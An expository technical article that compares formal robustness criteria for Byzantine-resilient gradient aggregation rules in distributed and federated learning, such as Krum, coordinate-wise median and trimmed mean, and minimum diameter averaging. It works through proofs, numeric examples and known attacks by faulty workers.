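# Formal robustness criteria for Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules

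## The problem an aggregation rule has to solve

A server uses an aggregation rule to combine vectors from many computers into one vector. The rule is Byzantine-resilient if its result stays close to the average of the correct vectors even when some of the computers send wrong ones. Such rules are used in distributed learning, in which several machines train one machine-learning model together, and in federated learning, in which those machines are phones or personal computers that keep their owners' data. A formal robustness criterion defines "close" precisely enough to allow proofs. A certificate is a proved statement that a given rule meets a given criterion with given constants.

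### One round of training

A model has a parameter vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ may run into the billions. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, and training lowers the loss by moving $\theta$ against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the distributed version a server keeps $\theta$ and $n$ workers hold the data. At the start of round $t$ the server sends $\theta_{t-1}$ to every worker. Each worker estimates the gradient on its own data and sends the estimate $g_i$ back. The server then applies an aggregation rule $F$ to the $n$ vectors and takes a step of size $\gamma$, the learning rate:

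$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,F(g_1,\dots,g_n).$$

In ordinary training, $F$ is the average. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the same loop with other choices of $F$ and calls this robust distributed gradient descent.

Up to $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, which means that they may send any vector. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on what they named the Byzantine generals problem. Byzantine behavior is not always malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels as causes, and adds that the phones and home computers used in federated learning are open to coordinated attack. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also includes software bugs and biased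 local data. A model that allows arbitrary messages covers all of these cases.

It also assumes a strong attacker. Byzantine workers know the rule $F$ and the vectors that the other workers send, and they can collude. The server is trustworthy and knows the bound $f$, but it does not know which workers are Byzantine. If a worker sends nothing, the server can record a zero vector in its place, so silence needs no separate treatment.

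The running case from here on has $n=100$ workers, of which $f=5$ are Byzantine. The other 95 form the honest set $S$. In general $S$ is a set of $n-f$ workers taken as honest, and the honest mean is the average of their vectors:

$$\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}x_i .$$

This is the quantity that the server would like to compute and that an aggregation rule has to estimate.

### Why averaging fails

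Suppose the server uses any fixed linear combination $F=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$ with non-zero weights. The plain average is the case $\lambda_i=1/n$. Let worker $n$ be Byzantine and let $U$ be any vector whatever. Then

$$x_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i x_i\Big)\quad\text{gives}\quad F=U .$$

This proof comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the conference paper above. In the running case, a single Byzantine worker makes the average equal $U$ by sending $100U$ minus the sum of the other 99 vectors, so the attack doesn't need the other four Byzantine workers. Setting $\lambda_n=0$ would stop the attack, but the server would already have to know which worker was Byzantine. A usable rule must therefore let each vector's influence depend on the other vectors.

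### The rules

CWMed, the coordinate-wise median, and CWTM, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, treat each of the $d$ coordinates as a separate list of $n$ numbers. CWMed returns the median of each list. CWTM sorts each list, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest entries, and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted entries of one coordinate, then CWTM returns

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(j)} ,$$

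which in the running case is an average of 90 numbers. Yin and colleagues state the trimming as a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and $\beta=f/n$ gives this formula.

GM, the geometric median, returns a point $y$ that minimizes $\sum_i\|y-x_i\|$, the sum of its distances to all the inputs. If the distances were squared, the minimizer would be the plain average, and the attack above would work. For one-dimensional inputs, GM and the median coincide.

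Krum scores each input vector by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest other inputs (93 in the running case) and returns the input with the lowest score. It ignores the more distant vectors because, as Blanchard and colleagues show, two colluding workers can defeat a simpler rule that sums the squared distances to all the other inputs. In the running case, suppose the 95 honest workers send 0, four Byzantine workers send 24,750 and the fifth sends 1,000. The average of all 100 numbers is then 1,000, and since the average minimizes the sum of squared distances, a server using the simpler rule picks the fifth worker's value. Krum's original guarantee needs $n\ge 2f+3$.

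Anyone judging a certificate for Krum should check which version of Krum it covers. Allouah and colleagues analyze a slight variant that scores each input over its $n-f$ nearest inputs, including itself, which is one more neighbor than the original uses. This difference can change the output, as the example below shows.

MultiKrum averages the $m$ inputs with the lowest scores, and is the same as Krum when $m=1$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define it this way for $m$ up to $n-f$ and cite several papers in which practitioners prefer it to Krum. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) fixes $m=n-f-2$ and notes that $m=n$ gives the plain average. In the 2017 preprint, MultiKrum instead runs Krum, removes the selected input from the list and repeats.

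Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) looks at every subset of $n-f$ inputs, finds the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1985 paper on robust statistics by Peter Rousseeuw. Its drawback is the number of subsets it has to search. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, there are 75,287,520 subsets of size 95.

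### Five numbers

Suppose four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth, Byzantine worker sends 100. The mean of the honest values is 2.5, but the mean of all five is 22. The median is 3, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops 1 and 100 and averages 2, 3 and 4. Krum gives 2 and 3 the same lowest score, so it returns one or the other depending on how it breaks ties.

Is an error of 0.5 small? That depends on how much the honest numbers differ among themselves. If every worker's number were ten times larger, each of these rules would err by ten times as much without being any worse. The usual yardstick is the honest variance, the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean:

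$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

The honest variance here is $(2.25+0.25+0.25+2.25)/4=1.25$. The median's squared error is 0.25, which is 0.2 times the honest variance. The average's squared error is 304.2 times the honest variance. Multiplying all the inputs by ten changes neither ratio.

A value of 100 is easy to spot, and the rules perform differently when the Byzantine worker sends a plausible value such as 4. The table gives the results for both values, with the relative error (squared error divided by honest variance) beside each result.

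| Rule | Result if the fifth worker sends 100 | Relative error | Result if it sends 4 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 22 | 304.2 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| CWMed, GM, CWTM | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Krum, original | 2 or 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Krum, $n-f$ variant | 2 or 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| MultiKrum ($m=4$), MDA | 2.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.45 |

MDA and MultiKrum recover the honest mean exactly against the absurd value. Against the plausible one, they do worse than the median because they discard the honest 1 and keep the extra 4. The original Krum returns 4. It scores each input over two neighbors, and the two 4s are at distance zero from each other, so each scores 1 while the inputs 2 and 3 score 2. The variant returns 3 because it counts a third neighbor, which raises the score of a 4 to 5 but that of the 3 only to 3. The plain average beats every other rule in the table against the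 plausible value. Performance against one attack is therefore very weak evidence of how good a rule is, and a certificate has to hold for the worst attack.

### Why some error is unavoidable

No rule can guarantee zero error when honest vectors differ. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a list of zeros and ones. In the running case, suppose the server receives 95 zeros and 5 ones. If the five ones are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If five of the zeros are Byzantine and the ones come from honest workers with unusual data, the honest mean is $5/95\approx0.053$. The list doesn't show which case holds, so any rule, however much computation it uses, returns the same number in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

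The same construction shows why Byzantine workers must be a minority. If 50 workers send 0, the other 50 send 1, and 50 of the 100 are Byzantine, either half could be the honest one. The server can't find the right answer even though the honest workers all agree. When $n>2f$, the $n-f$ honest vectors form a majority, so if they are all equal, a rule can return their common value. Farhadkhani and colleagues treat this as a sanity check that any rule meeting their criterion must pass.

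Honest workers rarely send the same vector, for two reasons. The first is sampling noise. To save time, a worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, so even two workers with identical data send different vectors. The standard assumption is that this noise has mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$. Larger batches reduce the variance.

The other reason is that workers hold different data. A phone in Lisbon and a phone in Osaka have different text on them, and their gradients would differ even if each used everything it had. Heterogeneity is the name for this, and a constant $G^2$ bounds it. Write $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ for the true gradient of honest worker $i$, computed on all its data, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)$ for the average of these gradients over the honest workers. The assumption is that, for every $\theta$,

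$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)\|^2\le G^2 .$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) write $\zeta^2$ for this constant in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* and stress that larger batches do not shrink it. They also show that heterogeneity can make a rule inaccurate even with no attacker present. If 51 of 101 honest workers send $-1$ and the other 50 send $+1$, the honest mean is about $-0.01$, but CWMed, GM and Krum all return $-1$.

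Heterogeneity is the harder of the two problems because it makes Byzantine workers difficult to detect. An unusual vector may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or it may come from the only worker with a rare kind of data and be especially valuable. As Karimireddy and colleagues argue, the server cannot distinguish the two.

### What a criterion has to fix

A robustness claim must specify which inputs it covers, what error it measures and what spread it compares that error with.

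Coverage comes first because two rules cannot be ranked against each other if their guarantees hold under different assumptions. Before 2022, many guarantees depended on assumptions about how honest gradients are distributed. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, some authors assumed tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian or exponential distribution, others assumed bounded gradients, and others assumed noise that vanishes as training goes on. The alternative is to require the bound to hold for every list of $n$ vectors and every choice of $S$, which anyone can check without reference to a training run.

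Requiring a bound to hold for every choice of $S$ is a strong demand because the outlier may be honest. If, in the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the worker who sent 100 is honest and the one who sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest mean is 27.25 and the median, still 3, is off by 24.25. But the honest variance has also grown, to about 1,765, and the relative error is 0.33. A bound on the error can hold in this case only if it scales with the spread of the honest values.

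An aggregation rule must resist attack while keeping its error small relative to something worth estimating. Yin and colleagues give the example of a server that outputs zero whatever the workers send, which no attacker can influence but which learns nothing. The criteria differ on what the rule should estimate. (α,f)-Byzantine resilience requires the expected output to point roughly along the true gradient, while (δmax,c)-robust aggregation and (f,κ)-robustness bound the squared distance to the honest mean, the first in expectation and the second for every input.

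The choice of spread measure in the denominator can change a coefficient by orders of magnitude. (f,κ)-robustness uses the honest variance, (δmax,c)-robust aggregation uses a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and a related criterion, (f,λ)-resilient averaging, uses the largest distance between any two honest vectors. In the running case, suppose 94 honest workers send 0 and one sends 1. The largest squared distance is 1, but the honest variance is only about 0.0104 because it averages over all 95 workers. A squared error of 0.01 is then 1% of the largest squared distance and 96% of the honest variance.

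## Checking direction: (α,f)-Byzantine resilience

The oldest of the three criteria, (α,f)-Byzantine resilience, checks whether the server's step points roughly along the true gradient. If it does, the loss falls, even if the aggregate is some distance from the honest mean. Blanchard and colleagues introduced the criterion in 2017 and proved that Krum meets it.

They assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same source. In any one round, the honest vectors are then independent draws of a single random vector $G$, whose mean $g$ is the true gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The $f$ Byzantine vectors may depend on those draws in any way. For an angle $\alpha$ of at least 0° and less than 90°, a rule $F$ is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions, whatever the Byzantine workers send and whichever places they occupy in the list:

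1. $\langle\mathbb{E}F,g\rangle\ge(1-\sin\alpha)\|g\|^2>0$;
2. for $r=2,3,4$, $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_k}$ with $r_1+\dots+r_k=r$.

The reason for both conditions is visible in a single training step. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as $\theta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta-\gamma F)\le\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\gamma\langle g,\mathbb{E}F\rangle+\frac{\gamma^2L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|F\|^2 .$$

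The first condition ensures that the middle term is a decrease. The second, with $r=2$, keeps the last term finite, so the decrease outweighs it when the learning rate is small enough. The third and fourth moments are used in a different part of the convergence proof, which shows that the parameters stay in a bounded region. The definition doesn't limit the coefficients of the linear combination, so two rules can satisfy it even if one gives far noisier output than the other.

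### A ball around the gradient

Proofs usually establish the first condition by showing that $\mathbb{E}F$ lies within some distance $r$ of $g$. It then follows that

$$\langle\mathbb{E}F,g\rangle=\|g\|^2+\langle\mathbb{E}F-g,\,g\rangle\ge\|g\|^2-r\|g\| ,$$

and setting $\sin\alpha=r/\|g\|$ gives the condition. In a drawing, $\alpha$ is the angle between $g$ and a line from the origin that just touches the ball of radius $r$ around $g$. Every point of the ball is within that angle of $g$, provided that $r<\|g\|$, so that the ball does not reach the origin.

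The converse is false. If $g=(1,0)$ and $\mathbb{E}F=(1,100)$, the inner product is 1 and the first condition holds with $\alpha=0$, but the angle between the vectors is more than 89°. The inner product condition alone guarantees only that the angle is below 90°. The ball bound inside the proof gives a tighter limit on the angle.

### The proof for Krum

Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance per coordinate, so that $\mathbb{E}\|G-g\|^2=d\sigma^2$. The root-mean-square distance of an honest vector from the true gradient is then $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, called the noise below. Krum scores each input by its distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other inputs. At least $n-2f-2$ of these neighbors are honest (88 of 93 in the running case), and the theorem requires $n>2f+2$ so that there is at least one. The proof bounds the expected squared distance from Krum's output to $A$, the average of the honest vectors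 among that output's neighbors.

Suppose first that Krum returns an honest vector $V_i$. The squared distance from $V_i$ to $A$ is at most the average squared distance from $V_i$ to its honest neighbors. These neighbors are the honest vectors closest to $V_i$, so this average is no larger than the average over all honest vectors other than $V_i$, which has expectation $2d\sigma^2$. Which vector Krum returns depends on the data, so the proof sums this bound over all $n-f$ honest workers and gets $(n-f)\cdot 2d\sigma^2$.

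Now suppose that Krum returns a Byzantine vector $B_k$, about which nothing is known except that its score is no higher than any honest worker's. Pick an honest $V_i$ and look at its score. The distances from $V_i$ to its honest neighbors are under control, as before. Its distances to Byzantine neighbors look arbitrary, but $V_i$ has only $n-f-2$ neighbors and there are $n-f-1$ other honest vectors. At least one honest vector is therefore not a neighbor, and it lies at least as far away as every Byzantine neighbor. This step explains the odd count of $n-f-2$. It bounds each of the at most $f$ Byzantine distances by an honest one, which in turn is at most the sum of the squared distances from $V_i$ to all $n-f-1$ other honest vectors. Dividing by the minimum number of honest neighbors of $B_k$ gives

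$$\frac{(n-f-2)+f(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\cdot 2d\sigma^2 ,$$

and the proof adds this once for each of the $f$ Byzantine workers. The two cases together give $\eta^2d\sigma^2$, where

$$\eta(n,f)^2=2(n-f)+2f\cdot\frac{(n-f-2)+f(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2} .$$

By the theorem, if $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma<\|g\|$, then Krum is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient with $\sin\alpha=\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma/\|g\|$. The moment condition follows from the same two cases. If the output is honest, it has the moments of $G$, up to a factor $n-f$. If it is Byzantine, the argument above bounds its length by a constant times the sum of the honest lengths.

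This proof has a gap at its start. Blanchard and colleagues bound $\|\mathbb{E}F-g\|$ by the distance from Krum's output to $A$, which assumes that $A$ has mean $g$. Each honest vector has mean $g$, but Krum selects the members of $A$ based on their values, which can shift the mean. Bounding this shift closes the gap. The squared distance from $A$ to $g$ is at most the sum of all honest squared errors divided by $n-2f-2$, so the shift is at most $\sqrt{(n-f)/(n-2f-2)}$ times the noise. In the running case, this raises the constant only from 15.9 to 17.0.

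The proof's bound is also looser than necessary. Krum returns only one vector, and the bound for a Byzantine output is the same for every $B_k$, so the proof needs to count that bound only once instead of $f$ times. This lowers $\eta$ from 15.9 to 14.2 with 100 workers. When $f$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, it lowers the growth of $\eta$ from order $n$ to order $\sqrt n$. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether such a reduction was possible.

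### What the noise limit costs

With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the formula gives

$$\eta=\sqrt{190+5630/88}\approx15.9 ,$$

so the noise must stay below about 6.3% of the gradient norm. A worker can reduce its noise by averaging over a batch of $b$ examples, which divides the noise by $\sqrt b$. If the noise of a single example is as large as the gradient, each worker needs a batch of about 254. If it is ten times as large, each needs about 25,400. Whenever training halves the gradient norm, the required batch quadruples. All this only brings $\alpha$ below 90°, and an angle of 30° takes four times as much again.

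Adding honest workers makes the limit stricter. With 1,000 workers, 5 of them still Byzantine, $\eta$ rises to 45.3 and the permitted noise falls to 2.2% of the gradient norm. Nothing suggests that adding 900 honest workers makes Krum three times as fragile. The increase in $\eta$ comes from a step in the proof that sums a bound over every honest worker Krum might have selected. That sum accounts for three quarters of $\eta^2$ in the running case.

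In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) define the variance-to-norm ratio as the noise divided by the gradient norm, and the variance-to-norm condition as a cap on that ratio. They describe the condition as the only existing way to test a rule for (α,f)-Byzantine resilience in theory. A direct check would have to cover everything that Byzantine workers might send. Because $\alpha$ depends on the noise level and the gradient norm, a claim that "Krum is (α,f)-Byzantine resilient" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

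### Convergence, and where the certificate lapses

Blanchard and colleagues use the certificate to prove that the true gradients $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ converge to zero with probability 1. Their assumptions include a three times differentiable, non-negative loss and learning rates whose sum diverges while the sum of their squares converges, as with $\gamma_t=1/t$. Far from the origin, the gradient must also point close enough to directly outward that the updates drive the parameters back. The proof first shows that the parameters stay in a bounded region, then that $\sum_t\gamma_t\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2$ is finite. Because the learning rates sum to infinity, the gradients must converge to zero. The result gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to choose the number of rounds.

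The remaining assumption is that a single $\alpha<90°$ satisfies $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma(\theta)\le\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|\sin\alpha$ at every $\theta$. This is troublesome because the gradient is zero at a stationary point, so the noise would have to be zero there too. Training is supposed to end at such a point, so the guarantee is weakest where training is supposed to finish. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their theorem to mean that the parameters reach a region where $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\le\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$ and the loss is "almost flat". That interpretation is sensible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

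*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) later gave a proof of that kind, which requires the variance-to-norm condition only where the gradient norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With learning rates $1/\sqrt t$, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over $T$ rounds is at most the larger of $\tau^2$ and a term of order $\ln T/\sqrt T$. This bound holds for finite $T$, but it never falls below $\tau^2$ and covers only the best round, which the server can't identify.

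The same paper shows that no rule can meet the original condition everywhere once workers add any Gaussian noise to their gradients, a standard way to hide their data and obtain differential privacy. Smoothness makes the gradient arbitrarily small close enough to a stationary point, while the added noise keeps its size. The argument applies to any noise that stays above some minimum size, including ordinary sampling noise. In their other 2021 paper, Guerraoui and colleagues show that with privacy noise, the batch must grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, or the fraction of Byzantine workers must shrink as $\sqrt d$ grows. For a model with 100 million parameters, $\sqrt d$ is 10,000.

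The theorem also requires all honest workers to draw from one distribution, and larger batches do not remove this restriction. Under heterogeneity, the honest vectors have different means, so the theorem no longer applies. This usually rules out the certificate in federated learning.

### Attacks that hide in the noise

Two papers from 2019 used the noise condition to design attacks. In *A Little Is Enough*, the Byzantine workers send vectors that differ slightly from the honest average in each coordinate. Such a vector is closer to the center than most honest ones, so Krum tends to select it, and the small shifts across many coordinates add up to a harmful step. Only one worker has to send the harmful vector, because Krum returns a single input. In *Fall of Empires*, the Byzantine workers send a small negative multiple of the honest average, so that the step points in a direction that increases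 the loss. The paper notes that the noise condition is never guaranteed when the variance is above zero, and that it becomes less likely to hold as training converges.

The second attack succeeds in the following example. Let the gradient $g$ have norm 1 and each honest worker's error have norm 1.2, in a dimension high enough that the errors are almost perpendicular to one another and to $g$. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about $2\times1.44=2.88$. Five Byzantine workers all send $-0.1g$, which is at squared distance of about $1.44+1.21=2.65$ from each honest vector and 0 from the other Byzantine ones. A Byzantine vector has four Byzantine neighbors and 89 honest ones, so its score is about 236. An honest vector has five Byzantine neighbors and 88 honest ones, so its score is about 267. Krum chooses the vector with the lowest score, so it returns $-0.1g$ and the loss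 rises.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives no guarantee at that noise level. The calculation also shows how conservative the theorem is. This particular attack stops working once the noise falls below about 1.05 times the gradient norm, while the theorem requires noise below 0.063 times the norm. Other attacks may succeed in between, so Krum's true threshold lies somewhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of about 17. Guerraoui and colleagues likewise found that training could reach reasonable accuracy even when their relaxed condition failed.

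Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that a certificate should not depend on vanishing noise, an assumption they call unrealistic and often violated. They instead have the workers average their own gradients over time, which brings the honest vectors closer together as training goes on.

### Noise limits for other rules

Other rules have certificates of the same form, which require the noise times $k$ to be less than $\|g\|$, where $k$ is a constant specific to each rule that replaces $\eta$. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proved such conditions for GM, CWMed and mean-around-median, which in each coordinate averages the $n-f$ values nearest the median. An appendix to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* lists the constants for Krum, MDA, CWMed and Bulyan. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, then averages the values near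 the coordinate-wise median of what Krum selected. The last two columns of the table are for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. The batch sizes assume that the noise of one example is ten times the gradient norm.

| Rule | Constant $k$ | Noise limit, as a multiple of $\|g\|$ | Batch per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | $\sqrt8\,f/(n-f)$ | 6.7 | 3 |
| CWMed | $\sqrt{n-f}$ | 0.103 | 9,500 |
| Krum, Bulyan | $\eta(n,f)$ | 0.063 | 25,400 |
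| GM | $\frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\sqrt{n-f}$ | 0.049 | 42,300 |
| Mean-around-median | $\sqrt{10(n-f)}$ | 0.032 | 95,000 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the rules, because every constant in it is an upper bound from a particular proof. A factor like $\sqrt{n-f}$ appears whenever a proof bounds the error of the worst honest vector by the sum of all the honest errors. Mean-around-median, for example, ranks last even though it averages 95 values per coordinate.

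MDA's small constant influenced system design. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) chose MDA for a system that also tolerates Byzantine servers, citing its practical resilience guarantees. But the listed constant is too small to hold for every noise distribution. MDA's error is at most $2f/(n-f)$ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The listed constant comes from replacing that largest distance with $\sqrt2$ times the noise, which is the root-mean-square distance between two given honest vectors. Among 95 workers, the largest distance can be far greater.

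The conclusion can fail even when the condition holds. In one example, each honest worker sends $-2.7$ with probability 94/95 and 100 with probability 1/95, plus a tiny jitter to break ties. The mean is about $-1.62$ and the noise about 10.5, so the noise times $k$ is 1.56 and the condition holds. Whenever at least one honest worker sends 100, which happens 63% of the time, the five Byzantine workers send 99. MDA can discard only five inputs, too few to remove all the high values, so it drops any honest 100 and the lowest of the rest, keeps all five Byzantine values and returns about 2.65. Otherwise it returns $-2.7$. The expected output is about $+0.7$, opposite in sign to the true gradient.

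### Corruption spread across coordinates

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* also introduces a more general attack model. The received vectors form a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and the usual attacker controls up to $f$ whole rows. The generalized attacker instead controls up to $f$ entries in each column, which may belong to different workers in different columns. Faulty transmission can cause such damage, for instance by flipping bits in individual numbers. A rule that meets both conditions of (α,f)-Byzantine resilience against this attacker has dimensional Byzantine resilience. This property is at least as hard to meet as the original, because the usual model is a special case of the generalized one.

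Krum is not resilient when the corrupted entries can fall in different vectors from one column to the next. With five corrupted entries per column, 20 columns are enough to put one in each of 100 vectors, which leaves Krum no clean vector to return. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule whose output is one of its inputs also fails. CWMed treats each column separately, and only five of the 100 values in a column are corrupted, so it keeps its constant of $\sqrt{n-f}$. Mean-around-median also works column by column and is resilient too. For GM, which uses distances between whole vectors, Xie and colleagues prove only the ordinary version of resilience.

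### From angle to error

In a second paper of the same year, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, dropped the angle. A rule is Δ-Byzantine resilient if

$$\mathbb{E}\|F-g\|^2\le\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ depends on $n$, $f$ and a bound $V$ on the total honest variance $\mathbb{E}\|G-g\|^2$. The gradient norm has disappeared, so the certificate holds at a stationary point as well as anywhere else. It still assumes identically distributed honest vectors. The variant comes in an ordinary and a dimensional form, and Krum again meets only the ordinary one.

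For CWTM, trimming $f$ values at each end, the bound is

$$\Delta=\frac{2(f+1)(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}\,V ,$$

which is $0.14V$ in the running case. For Krum it is $\big(2\eta^2+2(n-f)\big)V$, or about $698V$. The new rule that gives the paper its name, Phocas, averages in each coordinate the $n-f$ values nearest the trimmed mean, and its bound is $4.8V$. Phocas matched training without attackers more closely than CWTM did in some of the paper's own experiments, so these bounds do not rank the rules reliably either.

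An error bound guarantees a direction when the gradient is large enough. The squared distance from $\mathbb{E}F$ to $g$ is at most $\mathbb{E}\|F-g\|^2\le\Delta$, so $\mathbb{E}F$ lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt\Delta$ around $g$. If $\sqrt\Delta<\|g\|$, the first condition of (α,f)-Byzantine resilience therefore holds with $\sin\alpha=\sqrt\Delta/\|g\|$. For CWTM with 100 workers, this permits noise of up to 2.7 times the gradient norm, which is 26 times the limit proved for CWMed. When the gradient is smaller than $\sqrt\Delta$, the direction guarantee no longer holds, but the error bound does. Xie and colleagues show that, with a small constant learning rate on a smooth loss, the average expected squared gradient norm over $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$. Their theorem applies even if the noise does not vanish, because the bound accounts for it through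 $\Delta$.

### Recent certificates of this kind

The criterion is still in use. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) apply a rule such as Krum separately to each layer of a neural network and join the results. They treat the layers separately because layers can differ greatly in size. In one of their networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer has about 600, so the dense layer almost entirely determines the distances between whole vectors.

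They prove that the layerwise rule is still (α,f)-Byzantine resilient, with $\alpha$ equal to the largest of the layers' angles. They argue that this can improve the angle, because Krum's $\sin\alpha$ grows with the square root of the dimension and each layer has fewer dimensions than the whole. But they overlook that each layer's gradient is also shorter than the whole gradient. Suppose two layers each have noise 1, with gradient norms 50 and 20. In the running case, $\sin\alpha$ is 0.42 for the whole vector but 0.80 for the second layer alone, so the layerwise rule has a worse angle. The largest layer angle is always worse than the whole vector's angle unless the layers have equal ratios of noise to gradient norm, because the squared ratio for the whole is a weighted average of the layers' squared ratios.

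A better argument proves the claim. In each layer, the expected output differs from the gradient by at most $\eta$ times the layer's noise, which gives a lower bound on their inner product. Adding these bounds over the layers, instead of taking the worst angle, gives $\sin\alpha=0.38$ in the example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the summed bound is never worse than the bound for the whole vector, so layerwise Krum keeps Krum's certificate and may improve it slightly.

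Their second step, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, is less well justified. The two distances rank vectors identically when all the vectors have the same length, and García-Márquez and colleagues rely on clipping to the median length to make the lengths equal. But clipping shortens only the longer vectors, so the lengths still differ. The reported accuracy gains of up to 16% are evidence about performance and do not show that the rankings match. Several of the tests also use non-identical data, which the criterion does not cover. They also observe that researchers often treat GeoMed, one of the paper's baselines, as resilient without a formal proof. GeoMed in that paper returns one of the inputs, so the theorem for GM does not apply to it.

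*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) uses soft γ-Byzantine resilience, which drops the requirement that the aggregate be unbiased and weakens the bound on its second moment. The replication system in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* uses only part of the original theorem. It takes MultiKrum's robustness as given if at least $2f+3$ contributions arrive and rounding stays within a stated margin. Krum's theorem requires the same number of contributions, but it also requires the noise condition, and it covers a rule that returns a single vector. The 2017 preprint sketches a proof only for its own repeated version of MultiKrum and leaves open the version that scores the inputs in a single pass. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues proved that the single-pass version satisfies (f,κ)-robustness, which they describe as the currently accepted notion and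 which they report implies (α,f)-Byzantine resilience.

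## Checking error against pairwise spread: (δmax,c)-robust aggregators

Δ-Byzantine resilience bounds the error but lets $\Delta$ depend on $f$ in any way. Krum's $\Delta$ is $600V$ even when all 100 workers are honest, although the plain average would then have an error of $V/100$. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proposed a criterion whose permitted error shrinks to zero along with the fraction of Byzantine workers.

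### The definition

Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the Byzantine fraction, which is 0.05 in the running case. The honest vectors are independent random vectors that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\rho^2\quad\text{for every fixed pair } i,j\in S .$$

A rule $F$ is a (δmax,c)-robust aggregator if, for every $\delta\le\delta_{\max}$, every honest set $S$ of at least $(1-\delta)n$ workers and any vectors from the rest,

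$$\mathbb{E}\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le c\,\delta\,\rho^2 .$$

*On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) shows that $\rho^2\le2\sigma^2$ if all honest workers draw from the same data and their gradient noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$. This holds because the means cancel in the difference between two workers' gradients, while the variances add.

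The ceiling $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest Byzantine fraction that the guarantee covers. It cannot exceed one half, because above that no rule can limit the error. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that work in classical robust statistics aimed for a high ceiling and required only that the output stay finite. The constant $c$ adds a limit on the size of the error. A single honest vector from identically distributed workers has an expected squared distance of about $\rho^2/2$ from the honest mean, so a guarantee with $c>1/(2\delta)$ is weaker than what the server would get by picking one honest worker at random. In the running case, that threshold is $c=10$.

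Because of the factor $\delta$, the rule must return the exact average when no worker is Byzantine ($\delta=0$). It must also do so when all the honest vectors are equal ($\rho=0$). Adding honest workers lowers the permitted error, which is ten times smaller with 5 Byzantine workers among 1,000 than with 5 among 100. Krum's older noise limit, by contrast, became stricter as honest workers were added.

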